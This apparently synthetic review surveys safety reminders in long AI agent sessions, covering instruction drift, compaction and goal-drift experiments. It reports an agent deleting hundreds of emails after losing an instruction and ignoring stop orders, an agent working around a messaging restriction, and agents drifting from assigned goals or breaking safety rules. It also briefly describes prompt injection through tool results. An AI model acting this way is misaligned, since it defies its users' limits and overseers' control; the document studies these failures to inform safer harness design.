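# Performance costs of repeated safety reminders in long AI agent sessions

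## How safety reminders enter an agent's session

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools to run commands, read files or search the web, choosing each action based on the last result. A safety reminder is a short instruction that the software around the model inserts during the task to prevent harm or misuse, usually without showing the user. For example, it might forbid the agent from improving a program that turns out to be malware. Developers repeat these instructions because an agent can follow a rule less reliably over hours of work if the rule is given only at the start, a problem called instruction drift.

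Every copy of a safety reminder takes up room in the model's context and competes with the task for the model's attention. Some copies lead the model to refuse work it should do (over-refusal) or to make stray remarks about the reminder. Developers have to weigh these drawbacks against the gain in safety with little direct evidence, because few researchers have tested repeated safety reminders in long sessions. Most of what is known comes from related cases: reminders about the task, instructions given once, and ordinary chats.

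### One coding session, step by step

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* illustrates the cycle with a short session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model calls a tool that runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads the source file and its test file. In the third step it edits the source file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The fourth response reports the fix in one sentence and, because it contains no tool call, ends the loop. This job took five tool calls. A larger one, such as restructuring a module, can take dozens.

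An agent session is one continuous run of this kind, and the harness is the software that drives it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages the text the model receives. Managing the text matters here because the model retains nothing between steps. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that with each request, Claude Code resends the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the project's own instructions, and every earlier message and tool result, followed by the new material. All of this text is called the context. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are fragments that average roughly four characters. The harness inserts a reminder by adding tokens to the next request.

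An agent's context grows fast. y-agent's *Context Compaction*, an outside analysis of Claude Code's source code, estimates that one large source file takes up 8,000 to 12,000 tokens and a search across a big code base takes up 30,000. It estimates that a busy two-hour session produces more than 400,000 tokens, more than double the 200,000-token limit it assumes for the model. Some newer models have higher limits, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026 with a limit of a million tokens.

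When the context nears its limit, the harness compacts the session by replacing older parts with a summary. Anthropic warns that compaction may remove detailed instructions from early in the conversation. It doesn't remove the system prompt, which the harness sends again each time, but a rule that the user typed in the first message may be lost.

Agents can also save context space by handing part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with its own context. The subagent normally starts without the parent agent's messages, and only its final answer returns to the main session. According to Anthropic, it does load its own system prompt and the project's instructions. A safety reminder that exists only in the parent's history therefore doesn't reach the subagent unless the harness also inserts it into the subagent's context.

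### Where a reminder can sit

When the model in the session above has read both files and is about to edit one, its context contains, in order, the system prompt, the user's request, the three test failures and the text of the two files. The developer might want to enforce a rule against copying passwords out of the code.

The rule can go in the system prompt, at the start of every request, but each new tool result pushes it further from the end, where the model's next output begins. Designers avoid rewriting the system prompt mid-session to refresh the rule because a change at the start disrupts prompt caching, in which the provider reuses work it has already done on unchanged text.

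A reminder can also come directly after the user's message. Vectara's *Reminders*, the guide to a feature of that company's agent platform, describes how a developer attaches a text to a "hook", a named event such as the arrival of a user message. The platform then appends the text to what the user wrote, so it looks to the model as though the user had written it. Claude Code distinguishes its reminders from the user's text by putting them between "system-reminder" tags inside a user message or, on some models, in a separate message with the system role, according to Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts*. A developer who replaces Claude Code's standard system prompt has to add a sentence explaining the tags, because otherwise nothing in the prompt identifies the reminders as coming from the application and not from the user.

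A long agent session may have one user message followed by hours of tool results, so a reminder has to be added to the results to stay near the end. Vectara supports this with a second hook, which delivers the reminder with a tool's output, at the point where the model decides what to do with the data. The company recommends this hook for rules about handling that data, such as removing personal details. In the coding session, the password rule would follow the contents of the two files.

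A safety reminder placed in a tool result can look like an attack. Attackers hide commands in web pages and files for agents to read (prompt injection), and developers train models to distrust instructions that appear in tool results. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, the harness can instead add a message with the system role after the tool results and before the model's next output. (The interface rejects one placed between a tool call and its result.) This message carries the authority of the operator, the business that runs the agent, and takes precedence over a conflicting user message. However, Anthropic cautions that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 may treat a system message right after a tool result as untrusted text and ignore it, even if it is a safety reminder. For these models, the company advises moving the user's own words into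 the user message but leaving reminders from the harness where they are.

Finally, a reminder can appear at the end of one request and be absent from the next. This is the default in Pydantic's *System Reminders*, a component of an open-source toolkit for building agents. An earlier version added the reminder as user content, wrapped in the same kind of tag that Claude Code uses. The current version sends it as a system prompt, which gives it the same authority as the developer's instructions.

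### Persistent and temporary reminders

A persistent reminder stays in the history, so copies accumulate, while a temporary reminder is included in only one request. Pydantic offers both. In a session of 60 requests with a reminder on every fifth, a temporary reminder appears in 12 requests. A persistent reminder appears in every request from the fifth onwards, and the sixtieth contains 12 copies. In general, a persistent reminder added every N requests leaves R/N copies, rounded down, after R requests, as long as compaction removes none. A developer can cap the number of reminders, or have the harness skip a reminder while an identical copy is still in the history. With the second option, the harness adds a new copy only after compaction has removed the old one.

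Anthropic's interface has its own form of temporary reminder, in beta under a version dated August 2026. The harness marks a system message as valid only until the next user message, and tool results count as user messages. Once they arrive, the model no longer receives the text, although it stays in the stored history. Anthropic explains that to keep a rule in view throughout a run of tool calls, the developer appends it again after each batch of results. The model then has exactly one current copy, which is always near the end of its input.

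Published advice conflicts on where to put a rule that applies at every step, as most safety rules do. Pydantic recommends putting text that must always hold in the system prompt, and reserving temporary reminders for matters that concern the next step and persistent ones for duties that fall due several steps later. Vectara says that in a long session an instruction from the first turn is "effectively invisible by turn 40", and recommends reminders for anything that must still be true at turn 50. Neither company supports its position with measurements. A developer can do both, with the full rule in the system prompt and a short version repeated later, but the repetition is worthwhile only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

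### What makes a reminder appear

The trigger is the event that causes the harness to insert a reminder. The simplest trigger is a count, such as every fifth turn, though products define "turn" differently. Pydantic counts requests to the model. Vectara counts user messages and tool outputs separately, so a burst of tool calls does not affect the schedule for user messages. In Anthropic's description of the agent loop, a turn is one round of model output and tool results.

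Vectara's templated reminders fire on every matching event unless the developer sets a lower frequency. For crucial rules in long sessions, Vectara suggests skipping the first four to eight events and then firing on every third to fifth. For example, a reminder on tool outputs that skips the first six results and then fires on every fourth appears with results 7, 11, 15 and 19. If compaction happens after result 20, the counters return to zero, and the next reminder comes with result 27 instead of 23. Vectara chose this reset deliberately because compaction begins a new stretch of conversation. However, if the developer wrote a safety rule only as a reminder, the longer gap comes right after the harness has replaced the earlier copies with a summary. Each Vectara reminder also belongs to a single stage of an agent's workflow, so the developer has to repeat a rule in every stage if it should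 hold throughout.

Other reminders appear when the agent takes a particular action. For example, Claude Code once attached a malware reminder to file reads. The number of copies then depends on how the agent works. In the session with the failing tests, a reminder on every tool result would have appeared five times and one on every file read twice, while one on every fifth request would not have appeared at all. With a reminder on every file read, an agent that reads a hundred files receives a hundred reminders, even if all the files are harmless.

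Some reminders are added only after the session passes a certain length. Pydantic gives the example of a harness that adds "Wrap up soon." to every request after the twentieth step. The long-conversation reminder in Anthropic's chat app also depends on a length threshold.

A harness can use a classifier to decide when to insert a reminder. The classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as harmless and suspicious, and the harness inserts the reminder only when the classifier flags something. The closest design in Pydantic's toolkit is TrajectoryJudge, in which a second model reads the opening request and the latest activity and judges whether the agent is still on course. The second model's text enters the history only if the agent has strayed. The check normally runs alongside the agent and causes no delay. Pydantic contrasts it with LLMReminder, which has a model write a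 fresh statement of the goal every ten requests by default, whether or not the agent has strayed. Both tools are meant to keep the agent on task, not to make it safer, but Pydantic's ordinary reminders accept any condition that a developer can program, so a safety classifier could trigger them. Such a trigger avoids adding reminders to the many sessions in which nothing is wrong, but when the classifier misses a case, the model gets no reminder.

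Claude Code combines many of these triggers. y-agent lists 50 types of reminder in ten categories, including notes that a file has changed on disk, that a spending limit is near or that the user has switched to planning mode. Some reminders have a long and a short version. The planning instructions take up about 500 tokens when they first appear or after compaction, and about 20 while nothing has changed.

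### Safety reminders and task reminders

Few of these reminders concern safety. Piebald's *Claude Code system prompts*, a list that a software company extracts from the program's compiled code, had around 40 reminders in April 2026, and only the malware reminder was plainly aimed at misuse. The others cover matters such as open files, plans, budgets and to-do lists. One, 98 tokens long, prompts the model to use its task-tracking tool. Pydantic's examples also concern completing the task. They tell the model to stay focused on the original request and to run the tests before it finishes. Vectara does give a safety example, a rule against sharing internal documents without a manager's approval.

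Much of the research also studies reminders of the goal, and its results may not apply to safety reminders. A goal reminder supports the work, so if it has any effect, the agent should finish more tasks. A safety reminder restricts the work. It is irrelevant on most steps of most sessions, because the code is not malware and nobody is trying to leak a document, but the model still has to process it and decide that it does not apply. Evidence that to-do reminders help agents finish tasks is therefore weak evidence that safety reminders don't hurt performance. It is better evidence that text near the end of a long context still influences what the model does.

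Judging a reminder takes three measurements. Task success is whether the agent completes the work, which in the example means the three tests pass. Safety compliance is whether the agent follows the rule when it applies. Off-topic output is anything the agent writes that is unrelated to the request, such as an assurance to the user that auth.ts is not malware. An agent that refuses to touch the file complies perfectly but fails the task, so a single score would hide the problem. Off-topic output is the easiest of the three to misdiagnose, because the message stream that Claude Code passes to a developer's program omits the reminders. According to Anthropic, the developer has to log the raw requests to find out what triggered a strange remark.

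## Why early instructions lose influence as a session grows

A rule in the system prompt stays in the model's context, but the model can follow it less reliably as the session grows. Researchers have measured this instruction drift in chats and in simulated agent work, but they disagree about its cause. Possible causes are the rule's distance from the model's next output, the length of the context itself, and the content that fills it, including the agent's own earlier output. Compaction can also delete a rule that is outside the system prompt. Whether a reminder helps depends on which of these causes is responsible.

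### Attention as a weighted average

Before producing each token, a language model uses components called attention heads to combine information from all the earlier tokens. A large model has many heads in every layer. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation. A head scores each earlier token on how well it matches the current one. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, giving positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of what the tokens contribute.

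Because the weights add up to 1, a passage can gain weight only if other text loses it. Suppose that an instruction has m tokens and that the context holds n other tokens. Let each of the others have the score s, and each instruction token the higher score s + a. The instruction's share of the head's attention is then

m·e^(s+a) / (m·e^(s+a) + n·e^s) = m·e^a / (m·e^a + n).

Take an instruction of 50 tokens with a score advantage of 3. Since e³ is about 20, each of its tokens weighs as much as 20 ordinary ones, and the whole instruction as much as 1,004. Its share is 33% among 2,000 other tokens and 1.0% among 100,000. This fall is attention dilution. If the harness adds more copies with the same score, the share rises again:

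| Other tokens in the context | Share with one copy | Share with ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 33% | 83% |
| 20,000 | 4.8% | 33% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 500,000 | 0.2% | 2.0% |

Repeating the safety instruction reduces the attention given to everything else, including the task. Suppose the user's request also has 50 tokens and the same score advantage as the instruction. In a context with 100,000 other tokens, the request receives 0.98% of the attention when there is one copy of the instruction and 0.90% when there are ten. The loss is small because nearly all of the attention the copies gain comes from the files and logs that make up most of the context. If repeated reminders lower task success by a lot, reduced attention to the request is unlikely to be the main reason.

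These figures use invented scores for illustration. In a real model, each attention head has its own scores, which change with every token. A larger score advantage can also offset a much longer context. If the other text grows from 2,000 tokens to 100,000, raising the advantage from 3 to 6.9 restores the original 33%, and training might well teach a model to score instructions that highly.

Attention share alone doesn't determine a rule's influence, so a share of 1% may be enough for a one-sentence rule. An attention head's output also depends on what each token contributes, and a rule can act indirectly through text the agent wrote earlier, when the rule had more weight.

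### Instruction drift in chats

Li and colleagues tested whether models comply less as this share falls. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an order to always reply in French. They then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, and scored the reply with a short program, such as a language detector for the French prompt. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own system prompt less and less as the rounds went on, and gradually adopted its partner's. LLaMA2 models accept at most 4,096 tokens, so this change occurred within less text than one large source file adds to an agent's context.

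Li and colleagues tracked the system prompt's share of attention in one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply after each message from the partner. The formula above, with its fixed score advantage, instead predicts a smooth decline with every new token, whoever writes it. The researchers attribute the pattern to the model's own tokens staying close to the system prompt in its internal representation, while text from outside adds new directions. Tool results also come from outside, so an agent that mostly reads might lose attention to its instructions faster than one that mostly writes, although Li and colleagues did not test agents.

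Attention and compliance fell together in the measurements, and the researchers claim no more than that. Their next experiment comes closer to testing whether one causes the other. They changed the model's calculation so that the system prompt's share of attention, π, became π^k, with k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 1% becomes 10%. Compliance with the system prompt improved, so declining attention seems to contribute to drift in that model. But although the change added no text, accuracy fell on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and it fell further as the intervention grew stronger.

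LLaMA2 is long out of date, but newer models also drift in chats. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites 2026 work by Robinette and colleagues, who found that compliance fell systematically as conversations grew longer, across several model architectures.

### Position

The best-known evidence on position comes from *Lost in the Middle*, in which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Only one passage held the answer, and the researchers varied its position. Accuracy was high when that passage came first or last and low when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20%. With 20 or 30 passages, its worst scores were below the 56.1% it reached with no passages.

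That evidence suggests that the start of the input is a good place for a system prompt, but results differed with longer inputs. *HELMET* (2024) hid facts at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with facts in the most recent text. In the longest inputs, many models did better with facts in the middle than with facts at the start, where the system prompt sits.

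By 2025 the effect had largely disappeared from simple lookups. *Context Rot* (2025), a report by the database company Chroma, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma placed a sentence at 11 different positions in a long text and asked the models about it, and position made no notable difference. Position did matter in another test, in which models had to copy out a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it. They put the different word in the right place most often when it came near the beginning.

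All of these tests require the model to find something, and the wording of the request helps it do so. The model has to apply a standing safety rule without that help. When an agent is about to edit auth.ts, for example, nothing near the end of its context mentions the rule against copying passwords. One of Chroma's results suggests that applying a rule unprompted is harder. Accuracy fell faster with length when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning, and a request to fix failing tests has little in common with a rule about passwords. Position effects have disappeared from lookup tests, but this is weak evidence that they have disappeared for rules.

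A reminder addresses position more directly than it addresses the other causes. It puts the rule at the end of the context, which was a good place in every lookup test.

### Length

A long context may reduce a model's accuracy even if the model finds all the information it needs. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by inserting filler into short problems, between the information and the question. In a separate run, they asked the models to recite each problem word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

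In a stricter version, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that it received no attention. In the formula, n is then close to zero, so the filler cannot dilute anything. Even so, with 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score on adding up three given numbers fell from 97% to 47%, and Mistral-7B's fell from 66% to 32%. Dilution therefore can't fully explain the loss, at least in small models. Du and colleagues connect it to earlier findings that training leaves models with a bias towards certain positions in the input.

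In another variant, the researchers put the information right next to the question and moved all the filler, 30,000 blank spaces, in front of both. Llama's accuracy still fell by up to 20% and Mistral's by up to 17%. A reminder at the end of a long context is in the same situation, because the model still has to process a very long input even though the rule is nearby.

Larger models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 blank spaces between information and question, GPT-4o's score on school mathematics problems fell from 87.8% to 80.8%, but it made no mistakes on the sums at any length. Gemini 2.0's mathematics score rose by 6.2 points. Chroma still found a clear loss with longer, more natural text. It asked models 306 questions about past chats, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did markedly better on the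 short version, including those that reasoned before answering. But the full histories also contained irrelevant and misleading passages, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

A more recent paper, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), reports that task scores barely changed when models with million-token contexts did long agent tasks with compaction forced at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. If length did serious damage in that range, agents with a lower threshold should have scored higher, unless the detail lost in the summaries cancelled out the gain. For current models, length probably reduces task success only slightly up to a few hundred thousand tokens. The result covers only task success, which a model could maintain while following a safety rule less often.

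A reminder can't undo the decline in performance caused by a long input, and each copy adds slightly to that decline. The remedy is to shorten the input. Du and colleagues had Mistral first recite the relevant information and then solve the problem from that recitation alone. On mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, its accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. Compaction and subagents shorten an agent's context in a similar way.

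### Distracting content

Text lowers accuracy more when it resembles the information the model needs. In one of Chroma's tests, the hidden sentence gave the best writing tip the narrator had received from a college classmate. Chroma then added near misses, such as a tip from a college professor. Adding one lowered accuracy, adding four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the input. Surprisingly, all 18 models also did worse when the surrounding text was coherent than when Chroma shuffled its sentences.

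An agent's context is full of text that resembles instructions. A repository may contain a guide for contributors, comments about what programmers shouldn't change, and notes from an abandoned plan. A reminder can help by restating which rule is in force, but it doesn't remove the competing text.

The agent's own earlier output may be the most powerful distraction. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. Over more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, average performance was 65%, compared with 90% when the model got the full instruction at once. The gap appeared even in two-turn conversations, which are far too short for length to explain it. Laban and colleagues found that the models answered too early, guessed the missing details,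 and then relied on their own wrong answers when those details arrived.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the gap to a mismatch between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, report that frontier models still show the gap. They also trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to match, over several turns, their own answers to complete instructions. The trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance, so the weakness seems to come from training rather than a fixed limit of the architecture. A safety rule normally arrives in one piece, so the experiment is better evidence of how strongly early output shapes later output than of models forgetting rules.

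The same dependence appears in real chats. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) generated the next reply in logged conversations using different amounts of history. When they replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, the new replies were often as good as those based on the full history, with about an eighth of the context. In one example, the user asked for code that used one method of plotting data and later asked for code that used a different method. With its earlier answer in the context, the model carried over a setting that belonged only to the old method, which caused a bug. Without that answer, it wrote correct code. The four models tested included GPT-5.2, a frontier model of late 2025.

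Such errors can last for hours in agents. In *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) recalls a case from Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which an agent using the model played a Pokémon game. The player bribes a thirsty guard with lemonade in the 1996 original and with tea in the 2004 remake. The mistaken idea that it needed the tea got into the agent's context, and the agent spent many hours trying to find some.

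### Goal drift in simulated agents

The closest tests of early instructions in long agent sessions use a simulated investment fund. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) made a model the fund's manager and gave it a goal in the system prompt, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The model then received news items and emails that pressured it to pursue profits instead, but never ordered it to. The researchers scored goal drift from 0 to 1 by comparing the agent's investments with those it made without pressure.

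The wording of the system prompt had a large effect on drift. When the prompt plainly stated that the goal was profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When it added that profit was the only goal and that the agent should ignore emissions, drift fell significantly in all four models. Some of the apparent fading may therefore be due to instructions that were too weak from the start.

In a harder version, the agent first pursued profits as a means to an end and then had to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some of which came after more than 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking. Agents were more likely to drift by failing to sell stocks they should no longer hold than by buying new ones that conflicted with the goal.

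Arike and colleagues then removed possible causes one at a time. They tested distance by replacing the whole profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Nearly all the drift scores were much lower, so distance from the system prompt explained little. They tested imitation by keeping the user messages and replacing the agent's messages and tool calls with meaningless sentences. The more of these meaningless turns the context held, the less the agent did its job afterwards, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be the most affected. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the result suggestive. It still fits the findings from chats that a long record of behaving one way makes a model more likely to continue, whatever its first instruction was.

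*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure from news and emails, every model except the older GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero drift for 30 steps, so the simple form of the problem had disappeared in the newer models within about a year.

Some newer models still imitated earlier behaviour in their context. The researchers took a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal and had each newer model continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then rewrote the system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. The new goal was therefore at the start of the context, before the 15 steps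 spent pursuing profit. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched to the new goal.

Menon and colleagues changed the system prompt and deliberately sent no new message, so they didn't test whether a reminder would have helped. Several models correctly identified the current goal and put new money into the right stocks, but didn't sell the old ones. This suggests a limit to reminders that only repeat the goal, since these models had already identified it. A reminder that names the neglected step, such as selling the old holdings, might help more.

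The content of real coding sessions has a similar influence, though on models' manner rather than their goals. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They copied the context at various points, added an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model likes best, and compared the answer with one given after meaningless filler of the same length. Models tended to say they had no preferences after filler, but were more likely to pick a favourite after real work. On a 0-to-3 scale of how closely replies kept to an assistant's usual manner, 17 of 23 models lost at least 0.3 points.

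Since the filler was equally long, length can't explain the difference. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had a comparable effect, so the cause seems to be working material in general. The shift was already present at the earliest point the researchers measured and did not grow steadily afterwards, so reminders saved for late in a session would come too late to prevent this kind of drift. A change of tone is harmless in itself, but in plain chat without tools the same material also made models break a simple rule to output one command and nothing else. Each test used only about 30,000 characters of context, or some 7,500 tokens, so the results don't cover the hundreds of thousands of tokens that agents now accumulate.

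A reminder can partly counteract this cause, but probably not fully, because it restates the rule while leaving dozens of contrary examples in place. Ding and colleagues did restore the model's usual manner with one inserted exchange, but neutral insertions had a similar effect, which suggests that any interruption may be enough.

### Rules lost in compaction

A harness that summarises aggressively can complete a task of many steps within a short context (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026, *The Horizon Gap*). Such compaction therefore relieves the problems of position and length, and it can remove distracting material, but it can also remove the rule itself.

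*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this loss from attention dilution. It cites a 2026 study by Gamage, which found that prohibitions lose their effect as a conversation gets deeper and attributed this to dilution. *Governance Decay* attributes the same pattern to compaction deleting the prohibitions. The two explanations call for different remedies, because better attention cannot restore deleted text. A developer can tell which one applies in a particular session by logging the raw requests and checking whether the rule is still in them.

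In sessions with real users, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work, and exclusions such as "don't touch X", far more often than descriptions of what to build. The goal and the agent's progress leave traces in files that the agent can reread, but a prohibition that the user typed exists only in the context, so the agent can't recover it if the summary omits it. Many safety rules take this form. The stable task scores reported in the same paper don't show this loss, because an agent can still finish the task without the rule.

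In one of the benchmarks, agents also lost more rules as compactions accumulated. Ding and colleagues collected 57 sessions, 42 of which had been compacted, 169 times in total, or about four times each. If, purely as an illustration, each summary had a 90% chance of keeping a given rule, the rule would have a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of surviving four compactions.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. In an account that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Yue writes that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. It deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*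 (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents. Compaction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue sent three orders to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 in the evening. Those messages were new, so either the harness did not pass them on in time or the model did not obey them.

When compaction deletes a rule, a reminder can fully restore it if the harness takes the text from its own settings and not from the summary. The system prompt survives compaction, but an instruction the user gives mid-session isn't in the system prompt unless the harness copies it there. If deletion is the only problem, one reminder right after each compaction is enough, and the harness doesn't need to repeat the rule every few steps.

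## When repeating an instruction improves compliance

A reminder can restore a deleted rule, bring a distant one closer to the model's next output, or highlight the rule that matters for the next action. Repetition itself might also have an effect. Most experiments mix these four possible effects, and few vary the number of copies, which developers have to choose.

### Restating a safety rule when a task resumes

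The best evidence that safety reminders work in agents comes from *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), which tests agents on 103 tasks. In each task, a user gives an agent a job with a safety rule, chats with it about other things, and then asks it to resume the job. In one, the agent must back up a data file before deleting it. After 84 messages on subjects such as Kyoto's writers and Bauhaus buildings, the user asks it to delete the file. The researchers ran every task with and without the rule repeated in the final request, and with and without the long chat before it. The rule was always in the history, and the long chats added only about 6,000 tokens.

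Without the long chat, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of runs, whether or not the user restated the rule. After the long chat, that rate was 12.4% if the user didn't restate the rule and 1.0% if the user did. In four other large models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, restating the rule cut the rate from around 9% to between 0.2% and 2.9%. In all five models, restating the rule changed the share of tasks completed, safely or not, by less than three percentage points.

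The rule was in the context in every run, so its presence can't explain the improvement. The restated rule was also recent and relevant. A comparison on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, suggests that relevance matters a great deal. After the long chat, this model broke the rule while completing the task in 31.1% of runs. A general reminder to recover and follow every requirement that still applied left the rate at 28.0%, which is within the normal variation between runs. Adding the three earlier messages that best matched the wording of the request lowered it to 16.5%. The researchers' own method stores each safety rule when the user states it and adds it to any later request it applies to. These specific reminders lowered the rate to 4.3% and raised the share of tasks completed safely from 47.0% to 76.3%.

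The experiment's design favours reminders because the rule applied to the requested action in every task, whereas safety rules seldom do in real sessions. The rule was also repeated only once, and in the main comparison the repetition was in the user's own words. The experiment therefore can't show what effect a harness's reminder would have the fortieth time it appeared.

Even a 1% violation rate adds up over a long session. Shen and colleagues prove that if the chance of a violation at each risky action is at least ε, the chance of at least one violation in n such actions is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. If an agent takes 20 risky actions and the measured rates apply independently to each, the chance of at least one violation is 93% without the restated rule and 18% with it. That is a large improvement, but 18% is still too high for irreversible actions.

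The researchers therefore added a program that checks each proposed action against the stored rules before it runs. With both the reminders and the check, GPT-5.5 had no violations. On Qwen3.5-4B, the check worked about as well without any reminder, with violations in 2.1% of runs and safe completion in 77.1%. If a developer can write a rule as a check like this, repeating the rule to the model adds little safety. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software engineering agents, likewise recommends enforcing high-risk rules by intercepting tool calls and limiting permissions. One participant described an agent that spent nearly an hour finding a way around a restriction on sending messages.

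Two other papers from October 2026 tested short safety messages in agents. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) gave agents at most one message, late in a coding task. From the same point in each run, the researchers either let the agent finish, asked it to recheck its work for safety problems, or told it which safety step a second model, called a guard model, had identified as missing. With the guard model's guidance, many more solutions were secure, while the share that worked barely changed. Guard models that were better at spotting missing steps tended to improve safety more, which again suggests that relevance matters.

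*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-14B received a safety reminder before its next action at 32 points where nothing was wrong. The model still called a tool every time, and it called the expected function in 30 of the 32 cases (94%). The paper concludes that a constant reminder is safe for ordinary tasks, but 32 single steps are weak evidence for that. The two changed actions may be harmless, but an agent session can have hundreds of steps, and the test covered only one step at a time.

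### A memory agent that decides when to intervene

A harness can also have a second model watch the session and write reminders suited to the current situation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe such a system, a "memory agent" they built at Meta, in *Remember When It Matters*. It is meant to help another agent finish tasks, so the results are mainly evidence about task reminders, although some reminders concern rules.

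Before each step the working agent takes, the memory agent receives the task description, the last eight messages and its own notes. It first updates the notes, which contain lasting facts, such as requirements and file paths, and a record of what the working agent has tried and how it turned out. The notes also include a status field for progress and open risks, which the working agent never receives. The memory agent then either writes a short, temporary reminder based on the notes or does nothing. The design discourages reminders that give general advice or repeat what the latest tool result already shows.

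In one conversation, an airline customer claimed to have Gold status, but their record showed regular membership. Without the memory agent, the working agent accepted the claim and paid compensation. When the memory agent was present, it reminded the working agent to rely on verified records. The researchers found that helpful reminders often came just before an action that changed something, when the working agent was about to ignore a fact it had already received.

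Wu and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench, a set of customer service conversations with a simulated user. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on 85 Terminal-Bench tasks and from 55.0% to 61.8% on 278 τ²-Bench conversations. Some of this gain may come from the stronger model's judgement rather than from the reminders themselves. When Opus 4.6 did both jobs, the gains were only 2.4 and 2.5 percentage points (two more tasks and seven more conversations), which could be due to chance.

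The researchers also removed parts of the system to test their effects. The table shows the τ²-Bench results with Sonnet 4.5 as the working agent, converted from percentages to numbers of successful conversations.

| Version | Airline (of 50) | Retail (of 114) | Telecom (of 114) | Total (of 278) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory agent | 34 | 56 | 63 | 153 |
| Reminder only when the memory agent chooses | 39 | 65 | 66 | 170 |
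| Reminder at every step | 36 | 67 | 68 | 171 |
| All notes at every step, no selection | 37 | 60 | 66 | 163 |
| Reminders without stored notes | 31 | 62 | 76 | 169 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that selective reminders work better than constant ones. Selective reminders lead by 64.3% to 63.5% when the three areas are weighted equally, but that lead depends on three airline conversations. Over all 278 conversations, constant reminders succeeded in one more. The selective version also succeeded in two more retail conversations in the paper's main results than in this comparison, so differences of this size are probably noise. The experiment gives little reason to think that withholding reminders improves task success.

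These results don't show that a constant safety reminder is harmless. In the version with a reminder at every step, the memory agent wrote a new reminder for each situation, and the harness removed it after one request. The experiment therefore tested recent and relevant text. A fixed safety sentence that accumulates in the history is usually irrelevant to the next action, and no version in the table resembles it. The closest version supplied all the notes at every step and gained 10 conversations, while the two versions with tailored reminders gained 17 and 18.

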